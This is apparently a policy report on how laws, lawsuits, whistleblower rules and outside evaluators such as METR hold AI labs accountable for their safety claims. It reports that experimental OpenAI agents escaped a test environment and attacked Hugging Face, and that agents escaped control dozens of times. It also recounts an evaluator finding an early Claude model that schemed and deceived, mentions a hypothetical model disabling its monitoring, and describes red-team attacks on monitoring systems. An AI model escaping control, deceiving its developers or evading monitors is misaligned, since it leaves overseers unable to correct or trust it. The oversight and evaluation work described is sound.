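The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September. In May 2026 OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI promised to rate each new model from one to three in four risk categories, including loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published none of these ratings.

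OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and said the new document explained how its safety practices met legal requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

This allegation is much easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for a rating in the published reports. A court would still have to decide whether the new framework required OpenAI to publish its ratings or only to make them. Either way, SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks, along with the results. Precise promises are harder for a company to interpret in its own favor, but companies write their own frameworks and can choose to make fewer precise promises.

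### Suits under older laws

Most legal action over AI labs' safety claims in 2026 has relied on laws that predate SB 53. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026). The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

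Florida's complaint against OpenAI contains ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land. Of these three, only fraud would normally require the state to show that OpenAI knew its claims were false or was reckless about whether they were true, so Florida can sue without first deciding whether the company was lying.

In one of the disputed claims, an advertisement told parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections". A court can check whether the protections were always on more easily than whether a model's risk was low. Digital Policy Alert records that Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Altman in September. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had built safety protections for children into the product and would continue to improve it.

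These suits mostly concern harm to individual users, which SB 53 doesn't cover. The risk of losing control of AI systems became a legal issue in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 4 August, a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states sent OpenAI a letter about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was either (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

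That is an accusation of carelessness, which could be true even if OpenAI sincerely believed the environment was safe. California went further when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without the safeguards necessary to protect people. It says OpenAI had promised constant oversight of its experiments but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction) had escaped.

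"Ignored or missed" covers both deliberate deception and sincere bias. If staff saw the signs and said nothing while the company kept promising close monitoring, the promise may have been a lie, but if they explained the signs away, it may have been sincere. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If that is true, it makes a lie about this particular attack less likely, but also suggests that the monitoring was much worse than the company had claimed.

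California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may have concealed the rest, or it may have judged them too minor to publish. An investigator could check whether OpenAI already had a disclosure rule when the incidents happened and whether it applied the rule consistently.

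Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet decided whether California's allegations are true.

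California brought the case under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The first bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California courts have generally not required proof that a company intended to deceive. The state can therefore win without evidence of intent, such as an internal email, even though it alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in penalties. If it counted one for each of a million people who relied on a misleading statement, they would owe $5 billion. An order to change how the company tests its models could matter more than either figure, because it would apply whether or not the company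 believed its claims.

In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. They allege in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that several companies were investigating thousands of cases in which their models had acted outside human control. Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, but the nonprofits can ask a court for an injunction under the older Unfair Competition Law.

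### Why the Hugging Face attack may fall outside SB 53

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days, according to California, but it does not seem to have injured anyone. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

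An incident can also count as a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of what OpenAI's agents did may fit, but the company would be the first to judge whether the risk had increased. The committee's analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to cover only incidents that cause harm.

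A developer can therefore lose control of hundreds of agents and still have an argument that it had nothing to report. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Getting documents before filing a suit

Unlike shareholders who sue for fraud, government investigators can demand documents before they accuse anyone.

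The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, used this power in 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC had not publicly alleged that either company lied.

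Investigators may still struggle to get useful documents. California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In its lawsuit, the state complains that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state's account is right, it got almost nothing showing what staff believed at the time, so it had little evidence to distinguish a lie from a sincere mistake.

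### Who can report what?

An employee could provide that evidence. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, and an older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking.

| Person | What the law protects them for reporting | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| An employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (a "covered employee") | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
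| Any other employee | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| A contractor or outside evaluator | Nothing under these two laws | No protected channel |

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update each person who files a report every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except that it doesn't share a report with any officer or director the report accuses.

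A covered employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This makes it harder for a company to fire someone for reporting a danger and then claim the reason was poor performance.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls it a major success that employees can now report misleading statements about a lab's safety framework. Before SB 53, an AI lab that misdescribed its safety practices might not have broken any law, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection.

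The exception's reasonableness requirement should also help these employees. Suppose an analyst estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the company sincerely publishes 4%. Under SB 53, the analyst needs only reasonable cause to believe that the figure was misleading and that the company had no reasonable basis for it. If the law banned only lies, the analyst would need some reason to think that managers didn't believe the 4%. SB 53 therefore gives some protection to people who disagree with a sincere claim, which federal whistleblower rewards for securities violations do not.

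### Are the thresholds too high?

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) argues that the law's limits will discourage people from reporting reasonable concerns. To report a danger when the company has broken no law, an employee must judge whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Few engineers could judge that with confidence. Luskin notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the federal law behind the SEC's whistleblower rewards, has no comparable threshold.

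LawAI makes a similar criticism. New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person, but SB 53 would not protect an employee who warned that a model could kill 40 people. It also would not protect warnings about a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents, or about one that a human directs to carry out a cyberattack. The same definition limits the ban on false statements. A lab that lied about a 10% chance of killing 40 people would not break the ban, though other laws might apply.

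However, an employee doesn't have to prove any of this. They need only reasonable cause to believe it, a standard that LawAI says lawyers generally consider friendly to whistleblowers. An employee who can't estimate the number of deaths may still be able to report that the company has broken its framework or misled the public about a catastrophic risk. Limiting reports of danger to people who work on safety may also make the reports officials receive better informed, as LawAI acknowledges.

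This reply is weaker for contractors. Legislators removed them from the bill's protections, although AI labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Luskin and LawAI both criticise this exclusion. A contractor who finds that a lab has hidden failed tests may know more about the lie than most employees, but has less protection for reporting it.

The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which LawAI thinks is far too little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million. LawAI says employees can also sue for damages and an injunction, but Luskin is less sure about damages because SB 53 does not mention compensation or back pay.

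SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers a reward, although there is stronger evidence for rewards than for job protection. A reward set as a share of the penalty wouldn't help much, because the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A 30% share would be $300,000, which may be less than some AI researchers earn in a year.

LawAI also doubts that officials could do much with a report. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law. An employee who persuaded the state that the risk was 10% might therefore achieve very little if the company's 4% estimate was a reasonable mistake.

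### New York, Europe and Congress

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Her office said then that the state attorney general would be able to sue large developers for making false statements or failing to submit required reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law was due to take effect in January 2027. The higher penalty for repeat violations would give a lab more reason to correct its claims after a first violation, whether the false claim was a lie or a sincere mistake.

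The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group of people, including contractors and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks covering relatives matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. From August 2026, the directive applies to reports of violations of the EU's AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public about an imminent danger, which SB 53 does not explicitly do. But the directive protects reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who thinks a lawful product is dangerous may have less protection than a covered employee in California.

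US Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. Luskin reports that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who in good faith disclose a possible violation or an AI security vulnerability. They would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law or that the danger could kill a particular number of people. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

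A law like this would be better at exposing sincere bias, because people could report a danger that their managers honestly dismissed. It would probably also bring in more mistaken reports, and officials would need enough expertise to decide which ones to pursue.

### Does the ban reward silence?

A ban on false statements doesn't cover silence, and it is hard to enforce against vague statements. Suppose one lab publishes a 4% estimate of catastrophic risk and its test results, while another says only that it considers the risk acceptable. Critics can compare the first lab's estimate with the evidence, and an attorney general could argue that the estimate was unreasonable. The second lab's statement is much harder to prove false, even if its model is more dangerous. Lawyers at both labs might therefore recommend vague language, which would also make it easier for the labs' own staff to deceive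 themselves.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new model, so they can't stay completely silent. Its ban on false statements also covers misleading ones, so leaving out an important fact can break the law if it makes the rest of a statement misleading.

The exception also helps, since a lab that publishes an honest and reasonable estimate has little to fear if it turns out to be wrong. A stricter ban might have made labs more cautious about publishing anything. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to produce more evidence about AI risks, by trusting companies to disclose what they know and letting government bodies check it. On that view, giving honest mistakes some protection is reasonable if it leads to more disclosure.

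Companies issued fewer earnings forecasts after shareholder suits became harder to win, which also gives some reason to doubt that penalties make companies say less. But this may not apply to AI labs, because investors expect companies to publish forecasts, while a lab may not lose many customers by being vague about catastrophic risk.

But the required summaries may not reveal much. According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no standard for what they contain, and developers can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts material must give its reason and keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator may later be able to see what it removed.

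Legislators also removed a requirement to publish assessments of risks from models that labs use internally. Large developers instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months. The experimental models that attacked Hugging Face were in testing at OpenAI, so the public would most want to know what labs believe about their internal models. Confidentiality may make labs franker with officials than they would be in public. Officials can also compare a lab's private claims with its public ones. If a lab put a risk at 4% in its confidential summary and published 1%, the state would have written evidence of what the lab believed without needing a whistleblower.

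## How independent are the people who check AI labs' risk claims?

California requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but the developers' own staff do the assessments. A law against false statements does little about staff who sincerely read the evidence too favourably, unless someone with less at stake checks their work.

### Inside the lab

A lab's staff choose and run the tests behind a risk claim about a new model, then write a report on what the results mean. Other staff may challenge the draft. Executives then decide whether to release the model, and directors or trustees oversee the decision.

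| Step | Who usually does it | Their financial stake | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests and write the report | Employees | Usually shares as well as a salary | Managers |
| Challenge the report | Other employees, and sometimes outside reviewers | Shares for employees; varies for outsiders | Managers, who can also end an outsider's access |
| Approve the release | The chief executive and other senior staff | Often a very large holding | The board |
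| Oversee the decision | A board committee and, at Anthropic, a trust | Varies; Anthropic's trustees should have none | Usually shareholders; Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors |

Labs do not publish how many shares their risk assessors own, and none appears to have a public rule limiting those holdings. If an analyst owns $2 million of shares and a warning that delays a model would cut the share price by 10%, giving the warning would cost the analyst $200,000. Paying risk assessors entirely in cash would remove that cost. Managers could still dismiss them, though, and they would still work every day with colleagues who want the model released.

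The cost of delaying a model may soon become more visible to staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the company had issued a prospectus for a stock market listing by the end of September 2026. Once investors can trade the shares, staff will be able to see how a delay affects their savings.

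The executives who approve releases often have the most to lose. In 2025 Anthropic's policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post then held by co-founder Jared Kaplan. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides, and a board committee can review the decision. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but his career and reputation still depend on the company's success.

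Good advice is of limited use if the recipient can ignore it. Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to company emails, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If that account is right, some staff recognised the danger but lacked the power to stop the work. Arthur Andersen's standards group had the same problem with Enron.

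For its first sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) had an internal Stress-Testing Team review the argument that its models posed little danger. The team was not fully independent, because its members were Anthropic employees. Anthropic also showed the team and an outside reviewer all the text it planned to remove from the public version, and asked them whether the removals were appropriate. This makes it harder for the company to hide an awkward result by calling it a trade secret.

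Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a review by Claude of the section on whether Anthropic's models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Claude owns no shares and has no career to protect, but Anthropic trained it. A misaligned model would also be a poor judge of whether Anthropic's models are misaligned.

Anthropic's most independent body is probably its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects some of the company's directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). The trust had not used this power when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Longitudinal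 review*, an anonymous critique on anthropiclies.vercel.app, argues that the company's main weakness is enforceability, not sincerity, because Delaware law gives the directors of a public benefit corporation a lot of discretion. Directors with that much discretion could sincerely persuade themselves that a release serves the public.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has written the most detailed public reviews of a lab's risk reports. Most of these reviews concern Anthropic, which chose to give METR access.

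In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions allowed only coarse answers, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

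A small survey leaves a lot of uncertainty. If ten staff members answer and none thinks a model can replace them, as many as a quarter of all staff might still think so, at the usual 95% confidence level. The miscounted answer made the evidence look slightly more reassuring than it was, but this doesn't suggest a lie, because an honest mistake would favour the company about half the time.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because new evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. A reviewer who asked only whether the risk was low would have missed the problem with the evidence. A company that keeps using weak evidence will eventually be wrong about a more dangerous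 model.

The review led to changes. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published its original review alongside one that took the planned changes into account. For the updated review, METR could draw on a draft of Anthropic's internal review and on answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier project, a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). In that earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but had reasoned poorly in several places. METR's main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment testing was.

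In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it. A model can cross the threshold while the risk is still low, because an early warning should come before the danger. However, if crossing it would mean extra work or delay, staff have a reason to decide that the model falls just short.

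The evidence was loose enough that staff could honestly have put the model on either side of a threshold set at a doubling. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The two estimates cover different months and measure different things, so METR's doesn't prove Anthropic's wrong, but its range includes values both below and above a doubling.

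Anthropic had also rewritten two of its thresholds. One used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people seeking to build novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says Anthropic's models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The same evidence might have been enough to meet the old one.

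The company may have had good reasons to change the threshold, such as finding the old wording too vague to apply. But a reviewer who only compares a model with the current threshold can't judge whether the threshold should have moved. Clinical researchers solve a similar problem by registering their main outcome before they see the results. A lab could likewise have to get approval from someone with no stake in the decision before changing a threshold that one of its models is approaching.

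### What could Anthropic remove?

METR's freedom to report has varied between reviews. In September 2026, it gave a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release (METR, 2026). It had ten business days of access and ran a few tests itself, but relied mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

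The company had even more control over a review published in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they could not look for results the report left out.

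A lab's power to veto the publication of reviews can make the public record too favourable, even if labs rarely use it and every published review is honest. Suppose a reviewer criticises four reports out of ten, and the lab vetoes half of the critical reviews. The public sees eight reviews, and only two of them, or 25%, are critical. The real share is 40%.

METR's terms improved in October, when Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

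Anthropic shared internal data and made staff available for interviews for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that redactions had occurred and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

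Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how it trains models would be valuable to competitors. But readers can't check METR's reasoning without the redacted evidence. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is more reliable. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

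Anthropic's policy now lets it divide the unredacted material among several reviewers, according to Webull. This protects secrets because no single reviewer sees everything, but it could also hide a danger. For example, one reviewer might learn that a model can disable its monitoring and another that the model has tried to, without either knowing both facts.

### Other labs and other reviewers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also compared four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined whether AI agents working inside them might escape control. METR said each company could decide which of its non-public evidence was disclosed, but none had editorial control. It also said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. Comparing companies makes it harder for one of them to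 treat its own habits as normal.

Some reviews test a lab's safeguards directly. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that labs use to monitor their AI agents. A METR employee did this at Anthropic in March, and a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did it at OpenAI in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. Whether a vulnerability exists is easier to settle than whether risk is "low", because the company's own engineers can repeat the attack.

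The UK AI Security Institute is different because the British government funds it. On 1 December 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had each broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error had given the models extra starting access. It said the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities. The institute was confirming a claim that OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate, at least to regulators.

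Outside evaluators have occasionally given advice before a release. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British evaluator, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published the advice in the safety report for the finished model and said it had largely fixed the problem by then. This was better than a critical review months after the launch, but Anthropic decided for itself whether the fix was good enough.

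### Who pays the reviewer?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR roughly meets that standard. It assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and in August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in funding commitments in six months. But METR says AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them for its research.

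Evaluators can depend on AI companies in ways that don't involve money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, its authority depends on Anthropic's permission and its people are too close to the labs. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

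Social ties could bias evaluators for or against a lab. An evaluator may want to spare a friend who works there, but much of METR's social circle is also deeply worried about AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long funded work on catastrophic AI risk. One critic expects METR to be too soft and another expects it to be too harsh, and both could be right about different people.

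METR has at least disagreed with Anthropic in public, and its researchers changed their minds about AI's effect on research. Mowshowitz notes that they hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. People who only wanted to confirm their fears would have been less surprised. Gyges' point about permission is harder to answer, because Anthropic can let METR publish criticism this year and then not invite it back.

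Anthropic has a more ordinary commercial relationship with Accenture, the consulting firm. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside Anthropic (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

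Even if Anthropic's entire investment went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Accenture could easily afford to lose the contract, but Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluations, might find it much harder. Similarly, the partners in charge of Enron's audit depended on the account far more than their firm, Arthur Andersen, did. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and bad news about Claude could hurt that work.

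Anthropic said money for evaluators should come from a pooled fund or the government, but acknowledged that neither source existed yet. It also said there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, bring in outside assessors and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

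The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
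| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But each company employs its own monitoring team, hires its own auditor and writes its own internal standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

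The accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. An auditor could agree to examine only a few safeguards, or could review safeguards it had helped design. Two labs could then both claim to have passed an independent audit, even if one auditor had searched for serious problems and the other had only completed a checklist.

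Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors. The firms' interest is a reason to be sceptical of the particular rules they want, especially any that would exclude nonprofits such as METR. But evidence from Gujarat supports their concern about undercutting, since low fees had driven many of the most reputable auditors there to cut back or close.

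A company could hire an undemanding auditor in good faith. Its managers might sincerely prefer the firm that seemed most practical and understood the business best, and that firm might also be the one least likely to delay a launch.

### What Europe and the labs' own policies require

The European Union has more detailed rules in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

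Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate any model that poses a systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The companies also agree to give their own risk staff enough independence, and suitable incentives, to assess risks without bias. This commitment comes close to a rule about equity, but it doesn't forbid risk staff from owning shares.

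A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, another model that has already gone through the process. It can also skip the evaluation if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. Both exceptions are sensible, since repeating an evaluation can waste scarce experts' time. But somebody at the company has to judge whether the new model is similarly safe, and a sincerely biased judgment could prevent the evaluation that would have corrected it.

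The company also appoints the evaluator, so an evaluator who wants to work on the next model has some reason to judge the current one favorably.

The labs' own policies are generally looser. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic promises risk reports every three to six months, but only to "work towards a practice of" getting comprehensive public reviews from outsiders. A company could keep that promise for years without getting a complete review. Later changes strengthen the promise, since Anthropic must now disclose when it has redacted a public report and its trust can ask for a review.

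### Taking the choice away from the lab

If a lab shouldn't choose or pay its auditor, someone else has to. A pooled fund could collect money from every lab and use it to pay reviewers. Suppose six labs each contribute $50 million a year, and a separate body assigns reviewers at random, as researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. A reviewer who criticises one lab would keep the same income and might review another lab the next year.

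The reviewers' independence would still depend on who governed the fund. If the six labs controlled it together, no single lab could dismiss a reviewer, but all of them would benefit from reviewers who considered AI fairly safe. The labs might choose such reviewers because they sincerely found them the most reasonable. A government could avoid this by appointing governors from outside the industry, though political appointees have their own interests.

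Some proposals would also standardise the tests. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that labs hand their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them on every company's models and publish the results while keeping the questions secret. Sharing the tests would stop each lab from choosing the one that makes its own model look safest. The paper compares this scheme to Euro NCAP, which has published crash ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because a good rating helps to sell cars.

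But a crash is easier to define than a loss of control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that people are planning audits before there is much for an auditor to verify. Labs don't make standardised claims about risk, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A model might do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to pass. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

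If Cotra is right, auditors will at first be most useful for checking facts, such as whether a lab ran the tests it described, reported every result and installed the safeguards it promised. Those checks mainly expose lies and careless errors. Correcting a biased judgment about what the results mean would still require open argument about the evidence, which redactions make difficult.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest involves limited tests like those outside evaluators already carry out, and the highest is rigorous enough to support an international treaty. With this scale, a lab could no longer use the same word for a two-week test and a year-long investigation.

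### Government evaluators

Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government a larger role, but none had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the news outlet Transformer.

| Proposal | What else it would do |
|---|---|
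| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others |

An evaluator employed by the government could stay at a lab that wanted them gone. They could watch staff make decisions and wouldn't have to rely on documents the lab selected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but Anthropic can end METR's access. The SAFE AI Act would make the comparison more accurate.

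The power to block a release also matters, because a correct evaluation achieves little if only the lab can act on it. Under the White House accord, an auditor who concluded that a model was too dangerous would report this to the company that hired them, while under the three proposals the finding could lead to a government decision.

Expertise may be the hardest thing for a government to supply. Most of the people who understand advanced models best work for AI labs, own shares in them or have friends there. A long ban on hiring them would exclude much of the available talent, but evaluators who hope to join a lab later have a reason to avoid offending the labs. Even the best-known independent evaluator could send only six people to Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

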